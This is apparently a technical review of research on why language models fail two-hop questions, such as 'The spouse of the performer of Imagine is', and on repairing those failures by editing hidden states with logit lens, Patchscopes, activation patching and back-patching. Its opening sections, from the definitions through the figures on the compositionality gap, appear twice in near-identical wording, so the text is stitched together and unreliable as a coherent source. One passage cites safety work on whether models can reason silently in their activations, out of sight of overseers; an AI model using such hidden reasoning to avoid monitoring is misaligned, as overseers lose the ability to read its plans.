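# Repairing failed multi-hop reasoning in language models by changing their intermediate layers

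## Two-hop questions and the parts of a transformer that can be changed

A two-hop question is one whose answer requires chaining two facts, called hops, where the first supplies the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a language model, a network trained to predict how a text continues, has to complete. To do so from facts it has learned, the model has to combine the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" with the fact that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts but is never mentioned in the prompt.

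Language models often answer each hop of a two-hop question correctly on its own but get the combined question wrong, which is called a composition failure. Since 2023 several groups have tried to repair such failures by changing the numbers a network computes on the way from prompt to answer. Some supply the missing bridge entity, some edit the output of an attention layer, and some move an intermediate result back to an earlier layer. A repair that works also suggests what the network was missing and where.

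Two-hop questions also matter for safety. Balesni, Korbak and Evans study them in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) because overseers can read reasoning that a model writes down but cannot easily read reasoning that stays in its activations. If a model had to write out even two-step reasoning, it would presumably also have to write out a complicated harmful plan.

### Which failures count

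A model may answer a two-hop question incorrectly because it never learned one of the facts, such as who performed "Imagine". To rule this out, researchers test each hop separately. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by joining pairs of triplets such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). They counted a prompt as a failure only if the model completed "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but completed the combined prompt incorrectly. They then sampled evenly across types of bridge entity, which left between 202 and 595 failures for each of six models.

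The selection matters because many two-hop errors come from missing knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the two-hop questions of MQuAKE, a benchmark of chained facts, in a similar way in *Layer-Order Inversion*. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, missed 721 of them. In 420 of those cases it answered both single hops correctly but failed to combine them, and in the other 301 it got at least one hop wrong. For the older GPT-J 6B, only 298 of 860 errors were such composition failures, so testing a repair on all its errors would mostly test it on missing knowledge.

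*Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a single-hop question correctly once without stable access to the fact, in which case some supposed composition failures are really due to unreliable knowledge of individual facts. The usual check, which uses one prompt per hop, cannot distinguish between the two.

A model can also give the correct answer without identifying Lennon. It might produce "Yoko Ono" because she is a famous spouse, or because her name often appears near the word "Imagine". Biran and colleagues therefore ran each prompt in two truncated forms. One deletes the source entity, the thing the question starts from, and leaves "The spouse of the performer is". The other deletes the first relation and leaves "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered either form correctly, they discarded the question. This removed 10 to 14% of the prompts, depending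 on the model.

The filter can still let memorised answers through. A page in the training data may state outright that Yoko Ono married the singer of "Imagine", and a model that memorised the whole chain could pass both tests. Balesni and colleagues, reviewing earlier evidence, write that memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of the success on two-hop questions about real facts, and that training corpora are too large to search thoroughly. To avoid this problem, they taught models invented facts about the spouses and birth cities of fictional characters, in separate documents, and then asked for the birth city of a character's spouse. The models recalled the individual facts but composed them no better than chance. When one of the two facts came from ordinary pretraining, however, models could often compose it with an invented one. Models can therefore compose facts internally,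 but under narrower conditions than results on real facts would suggest.

### One pass through the layers

The models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Imagine" can end in the piece "gine"), and each token occupies one position. At every position the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a stack of layers updates it. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update is an addition:

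$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention output $a_i^{\ell}$ carries information from position $i$ and earlier positions. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms each position separately and where researchers have often found stored facts. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Because each sublayer only adds to this sum, a researcher can change one term, or overwrite the sum at one point, and let the rest of the network run from there.

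A position in the prompt never receives information from later positions. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the word "performer" comes before the song, so its hidden state cannot reflect which song is meant. The model can work out the bridge entity, "John Lennon", no earlier than the last token of "Imagine". This position is called the end of the first hop, because the description of the bridge entity is complete there. The model predicts its answer from the last position, the token "is". Either attention carries the bridge entity, or something computed from it, from the end of the first hop to the last position, or the model has to work out the bridge entity at the last position.

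To predict a token, a model runs through its layers once, from first to last. In a standard transformer, nothing computed in a later layer returns to an earlier one during this forward pass. Balesni and colleagues explain how this can make two-hop questions fail if a model stores facts in particular layers. Suppose the fact about who performed "Imagine" is in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 10. The model can answer each question separately but not the two combined, because layer 10 has already run by the time layer 20 produces Lennon. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, a random pair would be in the right order about half the time, and somewhat more often if the model stored some facts in several places.

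This picture is part of what may be called the hop-by-hop account, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. The account offers both a simple explanation for composition failures and a way to repair them, which is one reason so much of the repair work starts from it.

Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, avoids the difficulty without changing the network. The model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". Those words become tokens in its input, so the next forward pass starts at the first layer with Lennon already named. Only a single-hop question remains, and a composition failure is by definition a case where the model can answer that question. Any internal repair has to be judged against chain of thought, which Biran and colleagues concede would be far more effective than their own intervention for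 anyone who only wants the best accuracy.

### Reading and replacing hidden states

Three tools recur in the repair work. The logit lens reads a hidden state by projecting it directly onto the output vocabulary. A transformer ends by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ and turning the result into a probability for every token; the logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from the middle of the network:

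$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$$

If "Lennon" scores highly at layer 15, the hidden state there already points towards the bridge entity. The method needs no training, but it works poorly in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in a form the output matrix can translate. It also gives only single tokens, when a description would be more useful.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the model itself to translate hidden states into text. The method takes a hidden state from one prompt and inserts it into another prompt written to draw out its content. Biran and colleagues used a target prompt that pairs names such as Syria and Samsung with short descriptions and ends in the placeholder "x". They overwrote the hidden state of "x" with the state under study and let the model continue. If the continuation was about John Lennon, they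 counted the bridge entity as present. The layer that supplies the state is the source layer, and the layer that receives it is the target layer. Patchscopes can recover entities from early layers where the logit lens cannot. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge some ambiguity in the results, because the layers after the insertion keep computing and may add information that the state did not hold by itself. The model also was not necessarily using a name just because it can be decoded from a state.

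To test whether a model uses an activation, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run or another place. Liu and colleagues describe a version with three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally, and they record the probability of the correct answer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of the subject, here "Imagine". In the patched run, they repeat the clean run but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the corrupted run. The more the probability of "Yoko Ono" drops, the more that activation contributed. To repair a failure, researchers use the same operation but start from a question the model gets wrong and look for a replacement that produces the right answer.

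### How large the gap was, and is

Press and colleagues (2023) called the shortfall the compositionality gap. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found models in the GPT-3 family, now several generations old, failed about 40% of two-hop questions whose single hops they could answer.

Larger models have narrowed the gap, but slowly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks, including going from a book to its author's birth year and from a park to the capital of its country. Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to combine the steps in 72% of the examples whose single steps it could do, and the version with 405 billion failed in 39%. There was no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o failed in 49% and DeepSeek-V3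 in 41%. The corresponding reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer, failed less often, at 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 40% from Press and colleagues, who asked about celebrities and encyclopedic facts in full sentences, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick gave ten short worked examples and then a bare input.

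The failure rate also varies widely by task. On a longer list of tasks, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on between 20% and 100% of the combinations in each task. With that much variation, I would be wary of treating an overall rate near one half as strong evidence for the argument about facts scattered evenly over the layers.

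## Two-hop questions and the parts of a transformer that can be changed

A two-hop question is one whose answer requires chaining two facts, or hops, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. To complete this sentence from facts it has learned, it has to combine the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" with the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The prompt never mentions Lennon, who answers the first hop and is the subject of the second. Researchers call this unstated middle entity the bridge entity.

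Language models quite often answer each hop of a two-hop question correctly on its own but get the combined question wrong. This is called a composition failure. Since 2023 several groups have tried to repair such failures by changing the numbers a network computes between prompt and answer. Some supply the missing bridge entity, some edit the output of an attention layer, and some move an intermediate result back to an earlier layer. A repair that works also suggests what the network was missing and where.

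In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) study these questions for safety reasons. Overseers can read reasoning that a model writes down, but they cannot easily read reasoning that stays in its activations. Balesni et al. argue that if models struggled with even two silent steps, that would be some evidence that complex harmful plans also need written reasoning.

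### Which failures count

A model may answer a two-hop question incorrectly because it never learned one of the facts, such as who performed "Imagine". To exclude this cause, researchers test each hop separately. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by joining pairs of triplets such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). They included a prompt in their set of failures only if the model completed "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but completed the combined prompt incorrectly. After sampling across types of bridge entity, they had between 202 and 595 failures for each of six models.

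The selection determines which kind of failure a repair is tested on. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the two-hop questions of MQuAKE, a benchmark of chained facts, in a similar way. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, missed 721 of them. Of these errors, 420 were composition failures, in which the model had both single hops right, and in the other 301 it had at least one wrong. For the older GPT-J 6B, only 298 of 860 errors were composition failures, so a repair tested on all of them would mostly be tested on questions where the model lacked a needed fact.

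The usual check tests each hop with one prompt. *Composition Collapse* (2026) fairly objects that a model may answer a single-hop question correctly once without stable access to the fact. Some apparent composition failures are therefore due to unstable knowledge, and the usual check cannot distinguish these from real composition failures.

A model can also give the correct answer without first identifying Lennon. It might produce "Yoko Ono" because she is a famous spouse, or because her name often appears near the word "Imagine". Biran and colleagues therefore ran each prompt in two truncated forms. One deletes the source entity, where the question starts, and leaves "The spouse of the performer is". The other deletes the first relation and leaves "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the question. This removed between 10 and 14% of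 the prompts, depending on the model.

The filter can miss memorised answers. Some page in the training data may state outright that Yoko Ono married the singer of "Imagine", and a model that memorised the whole chain could pass both tests. Balesni and colleagues, reviewing earlier evidence, write that memorised answers can explain much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions about real facts, and that training corpora are too large to filter reliably. They therefore taught models invented facts, the spouses and birth cities of fictional characters, and then asked for the birth city of a character's spouse. Without written reasoning, the models could recall each fact but composed them no better than chance. When one of the two facts came from ordinary pretraining, however, models could often compose it with an invented one. So models do compose facts internally, but under narrower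 conditions than results on real facts would suggest.

### One pass through the layers

The models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Imagine" can end in the piece "gine"), and each token occupies one position. At every position the network keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update is an addition:

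$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention output, $a_i^{\ell}$, carries information from position $i$ and earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) output, $m_i^{\ell}$, comes from a layer that transforms each position separately, and researchers have often found stored facts in these layers. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. Because each sublayer only adds to this sum, a researcher can change one term, or overwrite the sum at one point, and then run the rest of the network as usual.

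A position in the prompt never receives information from later positions. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the word "performer" comes before the song, so its hidden state cannot reflect which song follows. The network can first work out the bridge entity, "John Lennon", at the last token of "Imagine", where the description of that entity is complete. This position is the end of the first hop. The model predicts its answer from the last position, the token "is". Either attention carries the bridge entity, or something computed from it, from the end of the first hop to the last position, or the model has to work out the bridge entity at the last position.

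To predict a token, the model runs through its layers once, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. In a standard transformer, later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones during that pass. Balesni and colleagues explain how this can cause failures if a model stores facts in particular layers. Suppose the fact about who performed "Imagine" is in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 10. The model can then answer each question on its own and still fail the combined question, because layer 10 has already run by the time layer 20 produces Lennon. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, a random pair would be in the right order about half the time, and somewhat more often if the model stored some facts in several places.

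This argument rests on the hop-by-hop account, the view that earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. The account offers a simple explanation for composition failures and a way to repair them, which is to get the bridge entity to the right layer in time.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, avoids the difficulty without changing the network. The model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". Those words become part of its input, so the next forward pass starts at the first layer with Lennon already named in the text. Only a single-hop question remains, and a composition failure is by definition a case where the model can answer that question. Biran and colleagues concede that chain of thought would be far more effective than their own intervention for anyone who only wants the best accuracy.

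### Reading and replacing hidden states

The repair work leans on a few shared tools. The simplest is the logit lens, which reads a hidden state by projecting it directly onto the output vocabulary. A transformer ends by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ and turning the result into a probability for every token; the logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from the middle of the network:

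$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$$

If "Lennon" scores highly at layer 15, this suggests that the state there already represents the bridge entity. The method needs no training, but it works poorly in early layers and gives single tokens rather than descriptions.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed using the model itself to translate its hidden states into text. Their method takes a hidden state from one prompt and inserts it into another prompt written to draw out its content. Biran and colleagues used a target prompt that pairs names such as Syria and Samsung with short descriptions and ends in the placeholder "x". They replaced the hidden state of "x" with the state under study and let the model continue. If John Lennon appeared in the continuation, they counted the bridge entity as present. The layer that supplies the state is the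 source layer, and the layer that receives it is the target layer. Patchscopes can recover entities from early layers where the logit lens finds nothing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge some ambiguity in the results, because the layers after the insertion may add information that the state did not hold by itself. A successful reading also doesn't prove that the model was using the name.

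To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run or another place. Liu and colleagues describe a version with three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally, and they record the probability of the correct answer, "Yoko Ono". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of the subject, "Imagine". In the patched run, they repeat the clean run but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the corrupted run. The more the probability of "Yoko Ono" drops, the more that activation contributed. Repairs apply the same operation to a question the model gets wrong, looking for a replacement that produces the right answer.

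### How large the gap was, and is

Press and colleagues (2023) called the shortfall the compositionality gap. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in Press and colleagues' results, models from the GPT-3 family failed about 40% of two-hop questions whose single hops they could answer. Those models are now several generations old.

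The gap narrows slowly as models grow. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it on four tasks, including going from a book to its author's birth year and from a park to the capital of its country. Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to combine the steps in 72% of the examples where it could do each step separately, and the 405-billion version failed in 39%. Khandelwal and Pavlick saw no improvement from the 70-billion version to the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. GPT-4o failed in 49% and DeepSeek-V3 in 41%. Reasoning models of the same generation, which write out their steps before they answer, did better, with OpenAI's o4-mini failing in 18% and DeepSeek-R1 in 31%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the older 40%, because Press and colleagues wrote their questions as ordinary sentences, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick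 gave ten short worked examples and then a bare input.

Failure rates also vary widely between tasks. On a longer list of tasks, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations. With so much variation, an overall rate near one half is weak evidence for the argument about facts scattered evenly over the layers.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully filtered of the 2026 measurements. The researchers kept a chain only if the model recalled every fact in it when asked directly, and they threw out chains in which Wikidata links the two ends. With reasoning switched off, the large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron failed 36 to 63% of the two-hop questions and at least 88% of the four-hop questions. When the researchers put the facts into the prompt, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the same models answered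 every two-hop question correctly. Their difficulty is therefore with combining facts held in their weights. Even combining facts in the prompt takes a lot of training to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The best of them got about 50% on a simple two-hop question with all its facts in the prompt, where guessing would get 33%.

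Smaller models show much the same gap. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B missed 45 to 49% of chains built from their own knowledge. They may have missed some because they didn't know the second fact, since they knew only 86 to 91% of the second hops. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew nearly every individual hop in 20 chains but combined the hops correctly in only 11 or 12 of the chains. When they failed, they typically gave the answer to the first hop, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

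Balesni and colleagues thought the gap might be shrinking with scale in frontier models, and the newest closed models do much better. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers some four- or five-hop questions that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gets right. Outside researchers cannot access the hidden states of either model, so they develop repairs on open-weight models, where they can read and overwrite every activation.

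## How failed compositions are located inside the model

If the hop-by-hop account is right, a composition failure should be detectable in the hidden states before the model outputs the wrong answer. The bridge entity should be missing from them, or appear too weakly or too late for the second hop. Li and colleagues looked for these signs in LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023.

### Sorting the wrong answers

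The researchers asked the model two-hop questions from MQuAKE, in up to three wordings each, and sorted the errors in 200 examples by the kind of answer the model gave. For one example of each kind, they applied the logit lens to the last position at each layer to see how strongly the hidden state pointed to the bridge entity. For comparison, they used the second-hop question alone, which names the bridge entity in the prompt.

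The most common error, at 36%, was stopping after the first hop, which Li and colleagues call incomplete reasoning. When they asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, the model answered "France" instead of Emmanuel Macron. "France" appeared in the middle layers, but less strongly than when the question named the country.

Another 15% were what they call distortion. The performer of "I Feel Love" is the American singer Donna Summer, but when they asked for the performer's nationality, the model answered the United Kingdom or Italy, depending on the wording. Summer's name did not become noticeably likely at any layer.

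The remaining failures in Li and colleagues' scheme are hasty answers. In 14% of the examples, the model gave a near miss. For example, it named Los Angeles or New York as the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated. The United States appeared only in the last layer, when no layers remained to look up its capital. In a further 12%, the model took a shortcut. Asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered "Italy", Chinaglia's own country, instead of England. "Association football" appeared only weakly. The readings for the prompt "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia" closely matched those for the full question, as one would expect if the model had skipped the sport.

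These percentages only count kinds of wrong answer, and 23% of the examples fit none of the kinds. The logit lens readings come from single illustrations, so nobody has shown that a weak bridge entity causes 36% of the errors. The "Work from Home" case is also a little odd, because a model that answers with an American city presumably had some information about the United States before its last layer, perhaps in a form that the logit lens can't read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only approximate.

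### Erasing the bridge entity

To find out whether the model uses the bridge entity at all, Li and colleagues removed it from the hidden state and watched what happened to the answer. They took the state $h_\ell$ at the last position after layer $\ell$ and computed the score it gives to every token in the vocabulary, $v_\ell = W_U h_\ell$. They then wrote down a second list of scores, $v_\ell^{*}$, identical to the first except that every token in the bridge entity's name gets the lowest score in the list. Finally they solved for a hidden state that would produce the altered list:

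$$h_\ell^{*} = h_\ell + W_U^{+}\,(v_\ell^{*} - v_\ell)$$

The matrix $W_U^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, translates a desired change in scores into a change in the hidden state. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, so generally no state produces exactly the altered scores, and the formula gives the closest fit. Where this approximation lowered the score of the correct answer at the edited layer, an added correction restored it.

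The model then computed its remaining layers from $h_\ell^{*}$. Li and colleagues measured the effect as the drop in the correct answer's probability after the erasure. Erasure at layers 15 to 20 made the correct answer less likely in both LLaMA-2-7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect at any layer. Information about the bridge entity in layers 15 to 20 therefore contributes to the answer.

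The size of its contribution is less clear. Before averaging, Li and colleagues set every negative effect to zero and rescaled each case to run from 0 to 1, which preserves the location of the effect but not its size. They also averaged over all 1,000 questions, not just the failures. The test is good evidence that the middle layers use the bridge entity, but it doesn't show whether a missing or weak bridge entity makes a particular question fail. They nonetheless chose these layers for their repair method, CREME, which edits attention outputs there.

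### Where the two entities become readable

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to compare failures with questions that the models answered correctly. They took the hidden state from every layer at the end of the first hop, inserted it at every layer of the target prompt, and sampled three continuations each time. The test is generous because any one continuation could reveal the bridge entity, and a 32-layer model produces nearly a hundred continuations per state. They repeated the procedure at the last position, looking for both the bridge entity and the answer.

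The table gives the share of cases in which they recovered the entity, followed by the mean first layer at which they did.

| Model (number of layers) | Questions | Bridge entity, end of first hop | Bridge entity, last position | Answer, last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | correct | 56%, 8.9 | 41%, 15.3 | 73%, 16.2 |
| | failed | 41%, 9.1 | 36%, 16.4 | 47%, 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | correct | 49%, 7.7 | 34%, 18.2 | 71%, 16.9 |
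| | failed | 48%, 7.4 | 37%, 17.9 | 33%, 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | correct | 46%, 8.9 | 37%, 14.3 | 74%, 13.5 |
| | failed | 46%, 11.9 | 25%, 15.3 | 40%, 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | correct | 63%, 27.1 | 46%, 35.2 | 86%, 30.7 |
| | failed | 57%, 29.2 | 46%, 34.5 | 50%, 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | correct | 75%, 5.4 | 75%, 11.4 | 80%, 14.1 |
| | failed | 78%, 4.9 | 67%, 9.2 | 65%, 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | correct | 73%, 5.0 | 66%, 12.2 | 77%, 13.5 |
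| | failed | 61%, 6.3 | 42%, 12.9 | 52%, 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the first hop several layers before the answer became readable at the last position, as the hop-by-hop account predicts. The bridge entity was also readable in 41 to 78% of the failures, so a model has often identified who performed "Imagine" even when it names the wrong spouse.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues conclude that models generally resolve the first hop at higher layers when they fail. Their results support this less firmly than the title suggests. The delay is clear in LLaMA 3 8B, at 3.0 layers, but smaller in LLaMA 3 70B (2.1 layers out of 80), Pythia 12B (1.3) and LLaMA 2 7B (0.2). In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failures, by 0.3 and 0.5 layers respectively.

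Small differences like these may be noise. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes readings from early layers can be random text that happens to mention a common entity, such as a large country. When they discarded the 90% of readings least similar to the question, the mean first layer where the bridge entity was readable in Llama 3 8B rose from 4.6 to between 5.4 and 6.3, depending on how they applied the filter. This shift is larger than the difference between correct and failed questions in half of Biran and colleagues' models. The means also leave out every case in which the bridge entity never became readable. Such cases make up more than half of the failures for LLaMA 2 7B.

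The delay is larger for the answer. It became readable later in failures than in correct cases, by 3.7 layers in LLaMA 3 8B and Pythia 12B and by 5.2 layers in LLaMA 3 70B. In these models, some of the delay seems to arise after the first hop. More surprisingly, the correct answer was readable at the last position in 33 to 65% of the failures, although the model then output a different answer.

### Blocking the route to the last position

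Biran and colleagues then used attention knockout to test whether information from the end of the first hop reaches the last position. They set the attention mask between the two positions to minus infinity for a window of seven layers, so the last position could not attend to the end of the first hop in those layers. If the model then stopped answering correctly, they concluded that the blocked layers had been carrying information needed for the answer.

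They combined this knockout test with two other signs of transfer: a Patchscopes reading of the bridge entity at the last position, and an attention or MLP output there that had the bridge entity as its top token when projected onto the vocabulary. At least one sign appeared in 78 to 97% of the correct cases and 71 to 95% of the failures. They don't report the knockout results separately, so it's unclear how much the knockout contributes to these percentages.

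In five of the six models, the transfer came earlier in failures than in correct cases. LLaMA 3 8B shows this most clearly. When it answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average and the transfer followed at 10.2. When it failed, the transfer came at 7.5, before the bridge entity became readable at 11.9. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model may pass information on before finishing the first hop.

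This explanation is attractive but uncertain, because they used a looser test for the failures. A failed question has no correct answer to lose, so they counted any change in the generated text. Blocking a few early layers may change the wording without removing anything important, and this alone could make the transfer look earlier.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the Patchscopes measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and divided the failures into two kinds. Suppose a model knows that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Moscow is the capital of Russia, but cannot name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. In the first kind of failure, the model still answers "Moscow" when given another description of Russia, so it can use the second fact in some contexts. In the second kind, no description of Russia in the dataset leads the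 model to "Moscow".

In Llama's failures where another description worked, the bridge entity was readable at the last position 60% of the time, at layer 9.8 of 32 on average. Where no other description worked, it was readable only 18% of the time, at layer 21.1 on average. When Llama answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable 68% of the time, at layer 13.2 on average. For Qwen's failures, the rates were 64% where another description worked and 19% where none did.

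This may explain why the averages in the earlier study look so inconclusive. Pooling the two groups of Llama failures, weighted by their number of readable cases, gives a mean of about layer 12.8, which is slightly earlier than for correct answers and hides the long delay in one of the groups. "Hopping too late" probably describes only some of the failures well.

### When the first answer crowds out the second

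Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, changed the word order by putting the entity before the relations, in prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct continuation is "Leopold". In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the song, so the hidden state at "Imagine" can already reflect them. In the Mozart prompt, the position of "Mozart" has access to neither relation, and the position of "mother" has access to Mozart but not to "spouse".

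The hidden states at "mother" are therefore exactly the same as in the one-hop prompt "Mozart's mother is", which should continue with "Maria". Yu and colleagues note that accuracy is lower with this word order.

One test covered 568 chains in which all three entities are people. It compared how Llama-2-7B ranked the correct answer, the bridge entity, and the person reached by skipping the first relation (for Mozart, his own wife Constanze). The correct answer ranked first in 52.3% of the chains, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping the first relation in 5.3%. The bridge entity therefore accounted for about 89% of the errors. The model chose among only three names, so these percentages are not the rates at which it would produce each name freely.

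To trace where the wrong name came from, they developed a method called logit flow. It splits the output of each attention and MLP layer into the contributions of individual neurons, where a neuron's contribution is a fixed vector multiplied by how active the neuron is. Each contribution $v$ gets a score for how much it raises the log-probability of the predicted token $s$ when added to the layer's input $h$:

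$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

This works for deep layers, whose neurons often directly make a particular token more likely, but neurons in shallow layers mostly act by activating deeper ones. Yu and colleagues therefore took the 300 most important attention neurons and measured how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows where the prediction comes from.

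The method was first applied to 889 single-hop questions. In a question about Mozart's mother, MLP neurons in the lower layers enrich the representation of the entity at the position of "Mozart", and attention neurons then extract its attributes. Because the relation hasn't appeared yet, these attributes include information about both his mother, Maria, and his father, Leopold. At the relation word and the last position, deeper MLP and attention neurons combine the attributes with the relation to select one name. By the upper layers, the representation at the position of "mother" points to "Maria".

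Yu and colleagues found that this position in the two-hop prompts had a significantly stronger influence when Llama-2-7B wrongly predicted the bridge entity than when it predicted the answer. Activation patching and the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar trend.

A model that draws more on "Mozart's mother" does worse on a question about her husband. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the layer at which the information arrives. The upper layers at "mother" have already turned Mozart's attributes into a prediction of "Maria". When the last position collects this information, it is too late for the model to look up Maria's husband, but her name is already in a form the model can output. The late information therefore raises "Maria" more than "Leopold".

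One weakness of the comparison is that logit flow traces whichever token the model predicted, which is "Leopold" in the correct cases and "Maria" in the false ones. A trace of "Maria" would lead back to the position of "mother" even if nothing unusual had happened there. The interference account seems plausible to me, but a better test would be to trace both names through the same failed prompt, or to remove the late contribution and see whether the model then predicts "Leopold".

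This account and the first diagnosis can both be right if they describe different layers. When LLaMA-2-7B answered "France" instead of Macron, Li and colleagues blamed a bridge entity that was too weak, whereas Yu and colleagues would blame one that was too strong. "France" may be too weak in the middle layers, where it could start the second hop, and too strong near the end, where the model can only output it.

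Liu and colleagues saw similar competition between the answer and the bridge entities when GPT-J and Llama 3 8B failed. Even in the deeper layers, the answer was often no easier to read at the last position than the bridge entities. They also found too little trace of the answer in the shallow layers, which they think matters because later-hop entities sometimes become readable before bridge entities.

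### Matching faults to repairs

If the bridge entity is absent, as "Donna Summer" seemed to be, rerunning the model's own hidden states may not help much, because they may not contain the name. The obvious repair is to supply the name from outside, which requires someone to know the answer to the first hop. In a variant of this fault, the bridge entity is present at the end of the first hop but never reaches the last position. One could then copy the hidden state to the last position without knowing the name.

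Back-patching copies a hidden state into an earlier layer, which could strengthen a weak bridge entity or give a late one more layers of processing. Yao and colleagues compared it with copying the state from the end of the first hop to the last position. Back-patching worked better on failures where the model could use the second fact in another context. Where the model could not, copying across positions usually worked better, which fits their finding that the bridge entity rarely reached the last position in those cases.

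If a composition fails because the bridge entity outscores the answer, strengthening that entity in the upper layers should make the failure worse. A repair would have to either suppress the entity's name near the output or send the information to lower layers that can still use it. Yu and colleagues took the second approach with back attention, which lets lower layers attend to hidden states from higher ones.

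Composition can also fail when the model represents the bridge entity clearly and early enough, but its later layers have never learned to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this in an 8-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on invented symbolic facts. The model learned every fact individually, and some also as parts of two-hop chains. It learned to answer new chains correctly if their second fact had appeared as a second hop in training, but accuracy stayed near chance if the model had seen that fact only on its own.

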